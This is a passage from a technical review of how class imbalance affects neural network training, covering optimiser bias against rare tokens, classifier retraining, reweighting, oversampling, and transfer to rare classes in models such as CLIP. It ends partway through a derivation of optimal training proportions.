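| Optimiser | Rare tokens: predicted / actual frequency | Divergence (nats) |
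|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 80% | 0.094 |
| Adam, β2 = 0.95 | 7% | 0.228 |
| Adam, β2 = 0.999 | 94% | 0.159 |
| AMSGrad, β2 = 0.95 | 87% | 0.124 |
| Coupled Adam, β2 = 0.95 | 84% | 0.124 |

SGD has no such bias in theory, so its 80% probably reflects unfinished training. The differences among SGD and the last three rows therefore mean little, but Adam's 7% is far outside that range. The bias cannot explain all of Adam's extra error, because Adam with β2 = 0.999 had almost no bias and still fitted the true distribution less well than SGD. All the adaptive methods used the same constant learning rate, so these figures do not rank the optimisers fairly.

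**Ways to avoid the bias.** AMSGrad divides by the largest v so far, so the divisor does not shrink while a token is absent. Coupled Adam averages v over the whole vocabulary. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) introduced it to fix a different problem with token vectors. Larger batches and a higher β2 also reduce the bias. Sign descent is an extreme case of the bias. In Kar's model, it keeps lowering the score of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches. Muon's standard implementation trains the output layer with Adam, so it does not avoid the bias.

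A higher β2 can hurt training. Kim (2026) shows in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* that a single large gradient can keep v high for many steps, slowing later progress. When Glentis and colleagues raised β2 from 0.95 to 0.999, Adam's validation loss rose slightly, from 3.112 to 3.145. Their batches were so large that the bias should have been negligible anyway. With 32,000 tokens and s = 1, even the rarest token would have κ of about 0.03.

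The bias is more likely to matter in fine-tuning and other training with small batches, and it may contribute to the crossover. Zhang and colleagues found that SGD's lead on web text at a batch size of 16 (4,096 tokens) nearly vanished when they tuned β2 separately and set it to 0.999. At that batch size, with β2 = 0.95 and an exact Zipf distribution, about 43,000 of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would have κ above 1, and together they would make up 17% of the text. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the change to Adam behaving much like SGD when β2 is close to 1. Both explanations could be true, but the researchers did not measure the probabilities of rare tokens.

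### An experiment to separate the explanations

Artificial text like Kar's would allow a direct test, because the experimenter can set the Zipf exponent s and knows the correct probabilities. The experimenter would train the same network at s = 0 and s = 1, with the same vocabulary and a wide range of batch sizes. Because changing the batch size changes either the number of steps or the number of examples, one set of runs should keep the number of steps fixed and another the number of examples. Each optimiser would need its own tuning, and the results should include test loss and predicted frequency for each frequency group.

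If imbalance slows SGD, then with the same batch size and number of steps, SGD should trail Adam by more at s = 1 than at s = 0, and the gap should come mainly from rare tokens. If gradient noise causes the gap, changing the batch size should change it by a similar amount at both exponents. Kar's bias would keep rare-token probabilities too low even after long training, and they would recover with a higher β2.

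Coupled Adam would be an especially useful comparison because it removes the separate scaling for each token in the output layer. That scaling causes the bias Kar describes and, according to Kunstner and colleagues, much of Adam's speed on rare classes. If rare tokens improved as quickly under Coupled Adam as under Adam, the scaling could not be the main reason for Adam's advantage. Running the test on more than one architecture would show whether the answer depends on the architecture, as it did on Heavy-Tailed ImageNet.

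## Does rebalancing change what a network learns, or only its class boundaries?

A better optimiser leaves the training objective alone, while rebalancing changes it, and that change could act on either of two parts of a classifier. The earlier layers produce the features h, and the output layer turns them into class scores, w_k · h plus a bias b_k. The boundary between classes i and j lies where their scores are equal:

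(w_i − w_j) · h + b_i − b_j = 0

Changing the output layer moves this boundary, but it cannot separate two images that have the same features. If imbalance damages only the output layer, a brief correction after ordinary training should be enough, but if it damages the features, rebalancing has to start while the network is still learning them.

### Two-stage training

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained a network's features and its output layer in separate stages. They first trained a ResNeXt-50 network for 90 epochs on ImageNet-LT, whose 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 images each, using the natural class frequencies. They then froze the features, reset the output layer to random values and trained it alone for 10 epochs, with every class appearing equally often.

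For comparison, they trained whole networks with other sampling rules, including a progressive one that moves gradually from natural to equal frequencies. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set:

| Sampling during feature training | Output layer | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Trained with the features | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Balanced | Trained with the features | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
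| Square-root | Trained with the features | 64.3% | 41.2% | 17.0% | 46.8% |
| Progressive | Trained with the features | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |
| Natural | Retrained with balanced sampling | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

Retraining the output layer raised few-shot accuracy by 19.3 percentage points and lowered many-shot accuracy by 4.4 points. It also beat every rule that rebalanced the whole network. When Kang and colleagues also updated the trained features using balanced sampling, overall accuracy was only 46.3%, or 48.8% with a step size one tenth as large. On this dataset, balanced sampling seems to have made the features worse.

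Another of their corrections needs no further training. After ordinary training, common classes had longer weight vectors than rare ones, which tends to give them higher scores and more of the feature space. Dividing each weight vector w_k by |w_k|^τ, with τ between 0 and 1, shrinks the long vectors most. This brought overall accuracy to 49.4% without changing the features or the direction of any weight vector.

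Kang and colleagues concluded that imbalance might not be a problem for learning good features. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they compared ways of sampling the same images and never added new rare ones. After retraining, few-shot accuracy was still 34.5 points below many-shot accuracy. This gap may remain because the features are worse for rare classes, or because fewer than 20 images are too few to place a boundary well. *Local Reference Geometry Residual Augmentation for Imbalanced Time Series Classification* (2026) cites studies in which imbalance also affected how the features of rare classes were arranged.

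### Retraining after balanced softmax

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, updated the two-stage method in July 2026. They train the whole network with balanced softmax, which already corrects for class frequency, then freeze the features and retrain the output layer on batches in which all classes are equally likely to appear. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT and on Places-LT, a set of photographed scenes:

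| Method | ImageNet-LT: many-shot | ImageNet-LT: few-shot | ImageNet-LT: all | Places-LT: many-shot | Places-LT: few-shot | Places-LT: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 22.4% | 46.0% | 39.2% | 6.6% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary, then retrained | 65.2% | 32.5% | 49.4% | 39.0% | 13.7% | 25.9% |
| Balanced softmax | 63.6% | 38.2% | 51.0% | 36.8% | 18.6% | 27.6% |
| Balanced softmax, then retrained | 54.5% | 45.1% | 49.4% | 26.2% | 28.4% | 28.4% |

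Retraining after balanced softmax raised few-shot accuracy by 4.5 to 14.0 points across all eight tested combinations of dataset and imbalance ratio. Overall accuracy rose in seven and fell on ImageNet-LT. On the two large datasets, retraining took 7% to 9% as long as the first stage. The features were frozen during retraining, so the whole accuracy gain came from moving the class boundaries.

Some of that gain probably comes from correcting for frequency twice. Let p_bal(k | x) be the probability of class k if all classes were equally common. In the first stage, the score of class k approaches log p_bal(k | x), which is right for a balanced test set. In the second stage, the classes are already equally common, but the loss still adds log π_k to each score. The score therefore moves towards

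log p_bal(k | x) − log π_k

which favours rare classes more than a balanced test set requires. The Places-LT results fit this explanation, since few-shot classes ended up with higher accuracy than many-shot ones. Terven and colleagues did not try other losses in the second stage, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Their results also qualify the advice to delay rebalancing until the features are learned. Training with balanced softmax from the start beat ordinary training followed by retraining on both datasets in the table, and on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT. It may have produced better features, but the comparison cannot show this because the output layers also differed. Retraining is also not the best available method. Terven and colleagues list a 2024 system that optimises groups of parameters separately and reaches 60.4% overall and 52.2% few-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT, though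 its network and training schedule may differ from those in the comparison above.

### Why loss weights can lose their effect

In some networks, the effect of loss reweighting disappears during training, although it should push the whole network towards rare classes. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relationship to the weights.

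When a network can't classify every training example correctly, it has to accept some errors to avoid others, and class weights change which errors it accepts. A large network can separate its training data, which means it can classify every training example correctly. Once it does, there is no tradeoff between training errors for the weights to change.

A one-dimensional example shows what happens to the boundary. Put a common-class example at x = −1 and a rare-class example at x = 1, and let the rare class's score minus the common class's score be ax + b. The boundary is at x = −b/a. When both examples are well classified, the cross-entropy loss is approximately

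ω e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b))

where ω is the weight on the rare example. For a given a, the best b is ½ log ω, so the boundary lies at

x = −log ω / (2a)

With ω = 256 and a = 10, the boundary is at −0.28, well towards the common class. But a larger a always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing a, and the boundary moves towards the midpoint, reaching −0.03 at a = 100. The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest example on either side. Byrd and Lipton drew on earlier proofs for linear networks, which show that gradient descent approaches this kind of boundary whatever the importance weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a formal theory of the effect in terms of margins.

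The maximum-margin boundary depends on the positions of the examples, not their weights. Duplicating an example therefore has no more lasting effect than increasing its weight, but removing distinct examples can move the boundary. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog images from the training set, the network favoured the larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

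Weight decay preserves some of the weights' effect because it prevents *a* from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, does not limit *a* and did not preserve the effect. Batch normalisation preserved some of it, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. When they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Fine-tuning normally lasts three or four epochs, so many practical training runs end while the weights still have an effect.

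The same arithmetic applies to corrections that add a fixed amount to each score during training, because multiplying a small loss by ω is the same as reducing the margin by log ω. Balanced softmax would also lose its effect if the scores could grow without limit. Terven and colleagues prevent this by keeping every score between −30 and 30.

Weights can also fail because they are too small. In *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance*, Panigrahi and Zhu (2024) trained a small classifier on frozen, pretrained features of satellite images. Multiplying the loss on rare labels by 1.5 to 10 had no consistent effect, but the common labels were roughly 150 times as frequent as the rare ones. Most images also had several labels, so increasing the weight on a rare label increased it on common ones too.

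### Why reweighting helps if training stops early

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the temporary benefit with a model in which both the output weights and each example's features are free to change. Half the classes are common and half are rare, with R times as many examples in each common class as in each rare one. The model minimises squared error.

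It has to learn three kinds of distinction, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to the strength of the corresponding pattern in the labels. If each rare class has one example, the strengths are:

- √R for telling common classes apart
- √((R + 1)/2) for telling common classes from rare ones
- 1 for telling rare classes apart

At R = 100, the model takes ten times as long to separate the rare classes from each other as to separate the common ones. With weights proportional to 1/√π_k, it learns both distinctions at the same time but separates common from rare classes about 29% later. This delay never exceeds about 41%, however large R becomes.

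Reweighting therefore changes how the features develop, giving rare classes distinct features much sooner. But with or without weights, the model eventually fits every label exactly and reaches the same scores.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis found a similar order in a small experiment with a real network, a convolutional network trained on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network had separated the common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare digits by step 150, but it did not separate the rare digits from each other until step 183. With weights of 1/π_k, it had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70, and its accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose earlier.

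The choice of digits affected the timing, since 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3, but reweighting sped up learning of the rare digits in every configuration tested. The theory covers only the fit to the training data and does not identify the best time to stop training. Stopping too soon may leave common classes poorly learned.

### Repeating the same rare images

Oversampling also risks teaching the network to recognise a particular background or pose instead of the class, because it repeats the same few images of each rare class. Training accuracy may then reach 100% while accuracy on new images of those classes remains low.

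A network can overfit rare examples without any oversampling, as Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*. They trained fully connected networks on 30 two-class tabular datasets, with imbalance ratios from about 2 to 129. On most of the datasets, training accuracy on the rare class first fell to zero, then rose to 100% or close to it. Test accuracy was still generally lower on the rare class than on the common one, and the gap tended to widen with the imbalance ratio. But on one dataset with a ratio of about 100, the classes were so well separated that the network learned both equally well.

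Random oversampling generally raised test accuracy on the rare class, but in most cases it lowered accuracy on the common class, and a large gap between the two remained on the most imbalanced datasets. Mustapha and colleagues stopped the oversampled runs after 10 epochs without improvement, so these runs do not show how much harm training longer on the repeated examples would do.

Image experiments show a clearer cost. Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. Accuracy on the balanced test set was:

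- 81.2% without oversampling
- 74.8% with balanced sampling throughout
- 83.2% with balanced sampling only after epoch 160
- 85.0% when random noise replaced some of the repeated rare images in that last phase

Balanced sampling lowered accuracy by 6.4 points when used throughout training and raised it by 2.0 points when used only late in training. The gain is less certain than the loss, because changing which CIFAR images were in the training set moved ordinary accuracy by up to 2.8 points. A smaller network, ResNet-32, lost only 1.6 points when balanced sampling was used throughout and gained 4.1 when it was used late.

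The result with noise suggests that repetition is the cause. A noise image contains no information about the class it is labelled with, yet it was more useful than another copy of a real image. Compared with late oversampling alone, adding noise images raised accuracy on the two rarest classes by 8.2% and lowered it on the two most common by 0.9%. The method needed a special form of normalisation that treats noise and real images separately. With standard batch normalisation, accuracy was 81.8%, lower than with late oversampling alone.

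**Synthetic examples.** Some methods create new rare examples instead of repeating old ones. SMOTE, the best known, interpolates between existing examples. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, worked out what this does to an accurate two-class model. Suppose the rare class has frequency π_1 and density f(x), and the synthetic examples have total weight w and density g(x). They raise the rare class's score, relative to the common class's, by

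log(1 + w g(x) / (π_1 f(x)))

If the synthetic examples match the true distribution, g equals f and the shift is the same for every input, so a class weight or a different decision threshold would have the same effect. If g differs from f, the shift also includes an error that varies with the input.

Hassanat and colleagues compared 91 oversampling methods with the best of three simple alternatives: no change, class weights or a tuned threshold. The median gain in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was under 0.01. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) also cites a comparison in which a strong model without rebalancing was competitive on most of 13 datasets. The results from Hassanat and colleagues support the idea that oversampling mainly moves class boundaries. They cannot show what it does to a deep network's features, because the study used logistic regression and boosted decision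 trees, which do not learn layers of features.

### Tuning ordinary training

Special methods for class imbalance may look effective partly because researchers compare them with poorly tuned ordinary training. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) gave every method the same improved recipe, which combined small batches, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images), label smoothing (lowering the target probability slightly from 100%) and averaging the network's weights over time.

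The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets after training at an imbalance ratio of 100. M2m alters common images until they resemble rare classes, and MiSLAS is a two-stage method:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss and sampling | 84.9% | 47.7% | 78.6% |
| Loss reweighting | 81.8% | 42.1% | 71.4% |
| Balanced resampling | 82.1% | 42.8% | 72.1% |
| LDAM with late reweighting | 84.9% | 47.2% | 76.0% |
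| M2m | 84.5% | 47.1% | 78.3% |
| MiSLAS | 85.1% | 47.3% | 78.1% |

Ordinary training matched or nearly matched the best special method on all three datasets, while reweighting and resampling throughout training were clearly worse. The training recipe can matter more than the choice of rebalancing method. Ordinary training reached 47.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 41.1% for the full two-stage method of Terven and colleagues, though they used a much smaller network.

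Several standard settings mattered more on imbalanced data than on balanced data. Small batches helped more as the imbalance grew. Augmentation improved rare classes much more than common ones. On balanced data, larger ResNets were always better, but under severe imbalance, accuracy on rare classes peaked at about 20 million parameters and then declined. In the language-model experiments, by contrast, larger models learned rarer facts. The results probably differ because the image networks passed over a small dataset many times.

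Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that ordinary training easily fitted all the training images, so slow optimisation did not explain the poor performance on rare classes. They measured how tightly the features of rare training images clustered around their class averages, which they treat as a sign of overfitting. With resampling, the nearest class average identified 97% of these images correctly, compared with 92% for ordinary training, but test accuracy was lower (82.2% versus 84.6%). The paper's text says clustering was tightest under ordinary training, but its figures show the opposite.

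These results are averages over all classes, so similar scores could hide differences in performance on common and rare classes. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 also scored slightly lower at an imbalance ratio of 50 than at 100 (84.2% versus 84.9%), which is odd because the less skewed set contains more images.

Weight decay is another ordinary setting that affects rare classes. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained language models on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay. As it rose from 0 to 1, the average training loss increased from 0.051 to 0.068 nats, while the loss that counts every distinct token equally increased from 0.066 to 0.163. Someone who watched only the average could easily miss the harm to rare tokens. Weight decay keeps class weights effective, but without them it favours common classes.

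### When to rebalance from the start

Rebalancing from the start still makes sense if the features and output layer must train together in a single run. Every rebalanced sampling rule that Kang and colleagues tried in that setting at least doubled few-shot accuracy. Balanced softmax is safer than full oversampling because it does not repeat images, and it gave better overall accuracy than late retraining in the comparisons by Terven and colleagues.

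The case is also stronger when the network never fits all its training data, for example because training is short, the model is small or the classes overlap. Class weights then continue to affect which errors the network makes. Language models that see most of their text only once also don't fit all their training data. Most of the evidence for late rebalancing comes from image networks trained for many epochs, so it may not apply to language models.

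Very severe imbalance is another reason to start rebalancing early. If minority collapse has also made the features of different rare classes identical, a new output layer cannot tell them apart. Oversampling during feature training can prevent this. Thrampoulidis and colleagues saw no collapse at the more common imbalance ratio of 100, so correcting the output layer later may still work at that ratio.

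## Do rare classes gain from what is learned on common ones?

Rebalancing adds no information about rare classes, but common classes might provide some. A network that has learned from thousands of dog photographs that lighting and background don't matter could apply this to a breed with only five photographs. If this knowledge transfers, skewed data does little harm to accuracy on rare classes. If the network instead learns each class separately, as in Hutter's model, it does equally badly on a class with 13 examples however many examples the other classes have.

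### What each answer predicts

An experimenter can test for transfer by keeping the rare-class examples fixed and adding common-class ones. After a correction for class frequency, test loss on the rare classes should fall if knowledge transfers and stay level if it doesn't. Without that correction, the loss could rise because the rare classes now make up less of the data. Ten times as many common examples could raise it by up to about 2.3 nats, even if the network's features are as good as before.

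In the worst case, common examples don't help. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved this for two classes whose inputs are single numbers between 0 and 1. They assumed only that the density of each class changes gradually from one input to the next. For any learning method, some pair of classes then exists for which the error on a balanced test set exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

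1 / (600 n_r^(1/3))

where n_r is the number of rare examples. The number of common examples does not appear, because even complete knowledge of the common class doesn't reveal where the rare class is more likely. A simple method based on undersampling achieves the same rate. At that rate, halving the excess error takes eight times as many rare examples.

Common examples do help if they follow the same rule as the rare ones. In a second result, a common and a rare group contain different inputs, but the same rule links inputs to labels in both, as it might for photographs of the same animals in two countries. Let τ be the overlap between the two groups' inputs, from 0 to 1, and n_c the number of common examples. The bound is then

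1 / (200 (n_r(2 − τ) + n_c τ)^(1/3))

With 100 rare and 10,000 common examples, the quantity under the cube root is 200 when the groups do not overlap, 1,190 when τ is 0.1, and 10,100 when they overlap completely.

Chatterji and colleagues also trained networks to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images and weighting the loss to compensate. Adding only dog images raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cat images raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. This matches the pessimistic prediction, but a network may learn little from a single common class that helps with a rare one. A dataset with hundreds of classes gives it more to draw on.

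### Rotation, background and stroke thickness

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested knowledge that should transfer easily between classes. Rotation affects images of every class in the same way, so a network that learns to ignore it in common classes could also ignore it in rare ones. Researchers call this invariance.

They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed images until the class sizes followed Zipf's law with s = 2 and a minimum of five images. The largest class had 4,828 of the remaining 7,864 images, while about 19 classes had only five each. They made three versions of this dataset, one with images rotated by random angles, one with varied background brightness and one with varied stroke thickness. Each image kept the same random change throughout training.

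To measure invariance, they applied a new random change to a test image x, which gives x′, and compared the network's predictions for the two:

D = Σ_k p_k(x) log [p_k(x) / p_k(x′)]

D is zero if the predictions are identical. If rotating an image changes the prediction from 90% and 10% for two classes to 50% each, D is 0.37. The average D was higher for smaller classes, so predictions for those classes were less invariant. This pattern held across all three changes, two network designs and 30 random choices of which characters were common.

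Small classes contain fewer characters as well as fewer angles. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues gave every class five original images and enlarged some classes by adding more altered copies of those five. The pattern remained, so it comes largely from how many different alterations each class contains. The network seems to learn what each character looks like at various angles instead of learning that the angle is irrelevant. Why this happens is still unknown.

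Switching to balanced sampling late in training reduced D overall, but the smaller classes were still less invariant than the larger ones. For a class with five images, balanced sampling shows the same images more often without adding new angles.

**A generative remedy.** Zhou and colleagues then trained a generative model on the same imbalanced data to turn one image into varied versions of itself. The model received no class labels, so it could apply changes it had learned from common classes to rare ones. They used it to alter about half of each training batch. For the photographic datasets, they restricted this to classes below a chosen size. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets, using the margin loss LDAM with late balanced sampling:

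| Dataset | Without generated changes | With generated changes |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, varied background | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Characters, varied stroke thickness | 50.4% | 56.8% |
| German traffic signs, s = 1.8 | 77.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 43.2% | 44.4% |

Invariance improved most in the smallest classes. Accuracy also improved, which matters because D alone can mislead. A network that gave every image the same prediction would have a D of zero. The common images therefore contained knowledge that rare classes could use, although ordinary training had not applied it to them.

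The generated images were imperfect, and using them for large classes lowered accuracy on those classes. The method did not help on iNaturalist, perhaps because the model could not vary an image without obscuring the differences between the many species. RandAugment, a set of hand-designed image changes, did better than the learned model on both CIFAR datasets with the ordinary loss, so a learned model is most useful when nobody knows in advance which changes to include.

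### Features learned without labels

Supervised training, which uses class labels, favours features that separate the common classes. It provides little training signal for other features of the same images, even those that would help with a rare class. Self-supervised training uses no labels. A typical method makes two randomly altered versions of each image and trains the network to produce similar features for both.

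Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, trained networks with supervised and self-supervised learning on balanced and imbalanced datasets of the same size, with imbalance ratios of up to 400. They then froze the features and trained a new output layer on a large balanced set. Imbalance reduced accuracy less for self-supervised features in every comparison. Even so, supervised features were more accurate on the original classes when the training set was reasonably large.

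Liu and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a three-class example. The two common classes differ along one direction, e_1. Their images also vary along a second direction, e_2, which does not help tell those two classes apart but would identify the rare class. They proved that, with very few rare examples, supervised training learns e_1 and mostly misses e_2. Self-supervised training learns e_2 from the common classes because their images vary strongly along it.

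They built a similar situation from CIFAR-10 images. Five common classes had 5,000 images each and five rare classes had ten. In a common image, the left half determined the label and the right half came from a random CIFAR-10 image. In a rare image, the left half was blank and the right half determined the label. After training, they froze the features and fitted an output layer on 25,000 labelled rare-class images. Accuracy on the rare classes was:

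- 70.1% with self-supervised features
- 44.3% with supervised features
- 36.5% with supervised features learned from the 50 rare images alone, about the same as with an untrained network

Common data therefore helped both methods, but it helped self-supervised training far more. The design favoured this result, though, because the random right halves came from all ten classes, so about half of the common images contained part of a rare-class object. The experiment shows that a network can learn from rare content that appears unlabelled in common images, but it provides less evidence about content that common images lack.

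Self-supervised training also still does worse on rare data. In another CIFAR-10 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the difference between training and validation loss was 0.081 for rare classes and 0.035 for common ones. Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, describe self-supervised features as thin where the data has few examples. They used an image generator to create variants of under-represented images, then continued training on the enlarged set. For each of five kinds of source data, this gave the best average over seven tasks among the methods they compared.

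### CLIP and class frequency

OpenAI's CLIP has one network that encodes images and another that encodes text, trained together to match each image in a batch with its own caption. To classify an image without further training ("zero-shot"), CLIP compares the encoded image with the encoded class names and picks the closest.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, compared CLIP with supervised networks on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives rank correlations with class frequency, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the classes fall in exactly the same order:

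| Training data | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, CLIP | Number of predictions, supervised | Number of predictions, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions (0.45 million images) | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| LAIONet (3.3 million) | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

CLIP's accuracy depends less on class frequency on all three datasets, but the larger difference is in how often it predicts each class. Part of its advantage therefore comes from better-placed class boundaries, which rebalancing could also provide, and only part may come from transfer.

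Wen and colleagues traced the boundary effect to the training task. A batch of 1,024 ImageNet-Captions images contains only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so CLIP never has to choose among all of them. When they trained a supervised network to choose among a small random subset of classes at each step, its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model whose captions contained only class names. They drew the extra classes in proportion to frequency, so a rare class was often absent, and common examples lowered its score less often than in normal training.

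With the images held fixed, captions that combined titles, descriptions and tags also gave higher accuracy than less informative captions, and a weaker link between accuracy and class frequency. A caption can mention a colour, a part or a setting that many classes share, whereas class labels treat all classes as equally different from one another.

Accuracy also rose, and became less correlated with class frequency, as the training set grew from a thirty-second of LAIONet to all of it. CLIP benefited too from YFCC images that matched none of the 1,000 classes, which a supervised network could not use because they had no labels. This result comes closest to the test of adding data from other classes, and it favours transfer. Web data did not help in itself, because its more extreme skew made models more biased.

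Wen and colleagues tested the limits by cutting some classes to one training image or none. CLIP trained from scratch on ImageNet-Captions failed on those classes, but did much better with a frozen text encoder from an existing CLIP model. A supervised network with class vectors from that encoder improved similarly, but only if it also trained on small random subsets of classes. With ordinary training, the output vectors of the missing classes became nearly identical, as in minority collapse.

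The text encoder had already learned about these classes from a much larger dataset, so the improvement is not transfer from the common classes in the training set. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) defines a method as transferring knowledge only if it does better on a rare class than learning from that class's few examples alone, and it excludes gains from a large pretrained model.

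### Rare concepts in large pretrained models

A caption search found fewer than ten matches in YFCC-15M for 29 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. CLIP trained from scratch on that dataset had at least 50% accuracy on 12 of those classes. Accuracy was 72% for "potter's wheel" and 6% for "curly-coated retriever", which each had one matching caption. Two dog breeds with no matching captions reached 48% and 20%, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing, although the search may have missed some images.

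Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, reported a more pessimistic result. Across 4,029 concepts, CLIP's average accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency in the training data. The trend persisted after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images.

The two studies are compatible. Udandarao and colleagues averaged over concepts of similar frequency, which makes the trend easier to see. Wen and colleagues correlated frequency with accuracy across individual classes, and accuracy varies widely among classes of similar frequency. When they averaged in the same way, they also found that rare classes did worse. Frequency is therefore a poor predictor of a single class's accuracy, even though accuracy rises with frequency on average.

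An experiment with CLIP confirms that rare concepts still lack examples, and that learning common concepts does not fully make up for the shortage. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped web images into clusters and drew more often from the small ones. With the same total number of training images, accuracy on 290 rare categories rose from 36.2% to 46.5%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2%.

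A model that has learned individual objects may still fail to recognize them in combination. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on images that combined an ImageNet object with other objects. Accuracy closely tracked how much more often the concepts appeared together in the training data than chance would predict (r = 0.99), with a gap of 18 percentage points. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that how often each object appeared separately predicted performance on combinations absent from training. Learning individual objects can therefore help a model with new combinations, but the benefit depends on how well it has learned each object.

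Fine-tuning a pretrained model on skewed data brings back some of the gap between common and rare classes. In *TARS*, Park, Kim and Ro (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on small datasets of squirrels, damselflies, birds and crop pests. Rare species still did much worse than common ones, even with reweighting or balanced sampling. Further training with rewards for correct answers did not consistently help rare species until Park and colleagues gave more weight to classes that were both rare and poorly recognised. On scientific images, *SciLT* (2026) found that fine-tuning large pretrained models sometimes helped but could worsen results on chest X-rays. In that study, features from the second-to-last layer were more useful for rare classes.

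### Which classes can borrow

Rare classes gain most from common ones when their distinguishing features also occur in common images and the training task encourages the network to learn those features. In object detection, for example, *SimLTD* (2024) reports that networks with better pretrained features generally detected more of the 337 classes that appear in at most ten images of the LVIS dataset. Shared skills can also help, as in the state-tracking task, where knowing common rearrangements helped a network learn rare ones. A meaningful class name helps further, because a text encoder can place the class near related ones before the network has seen any labelled images.

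Rare classes gain less from what is learned on common ones when telling them apart depends on details the network didn't need to learn for the common classes. Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of even large CLIP models depended on class frequency for bird species, flowers and satellite images. On ImageNet, these models' remaining errors were mostly confusions with a few very similar classes. General knowledge of dogs can help a network recognize a terrier, but the network needs examples of the particular breed to identify it.

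Learning common classes doesn't help with rare ones when the classes share nothing, as with the fictional people in the earlier experiments, whose facts are unrelated. Models that treat every class as independent fit this case well. Rare words probably benefit partly, since they share grammar and word parts with common words but often involve facts of their own. Nearly all the direct tests of transfer between classes use images, so how much a language model's rare tokens gain from its common ones remains unmeasured.

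## Which training proportions give the lowest test loss?

A rare class needs more examples of its own when little of what the network learns from common classes helps with it. If the total number of training examples is fixed, each extra rare example replaces a common one. The proportions that give the lowest test loss depend on how often each class appears in the test set and how quickly its loss falls with more examples.

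### The basic rule

Suppose an experimenter can collect N new training examples in any proportions. In this section, p_k is the share of test examples that belong to class k, not a predicted probability, and n_k is the number of training examples of that class. Assume that the test loss on class k, measured above its lowest possible value, is n_k^(−β), and that examples of one class don't affect the loss on any other. The quantity to minimise is

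L = p_1 n_1^(−β) + p_2 n_2^(−β) + … + p_K n_K^(−β), with n_1 + n_2 + … + n_K = N

One more example of class k lowers L by about βp_k n_k^(−(1+β)). If this gain is larger for one class than for another, moving an example to the class with the larger gain lowers L. At the best split the gain is therefore the same for every class, which means that

n_k ∝ p_k^(1/(1+β))

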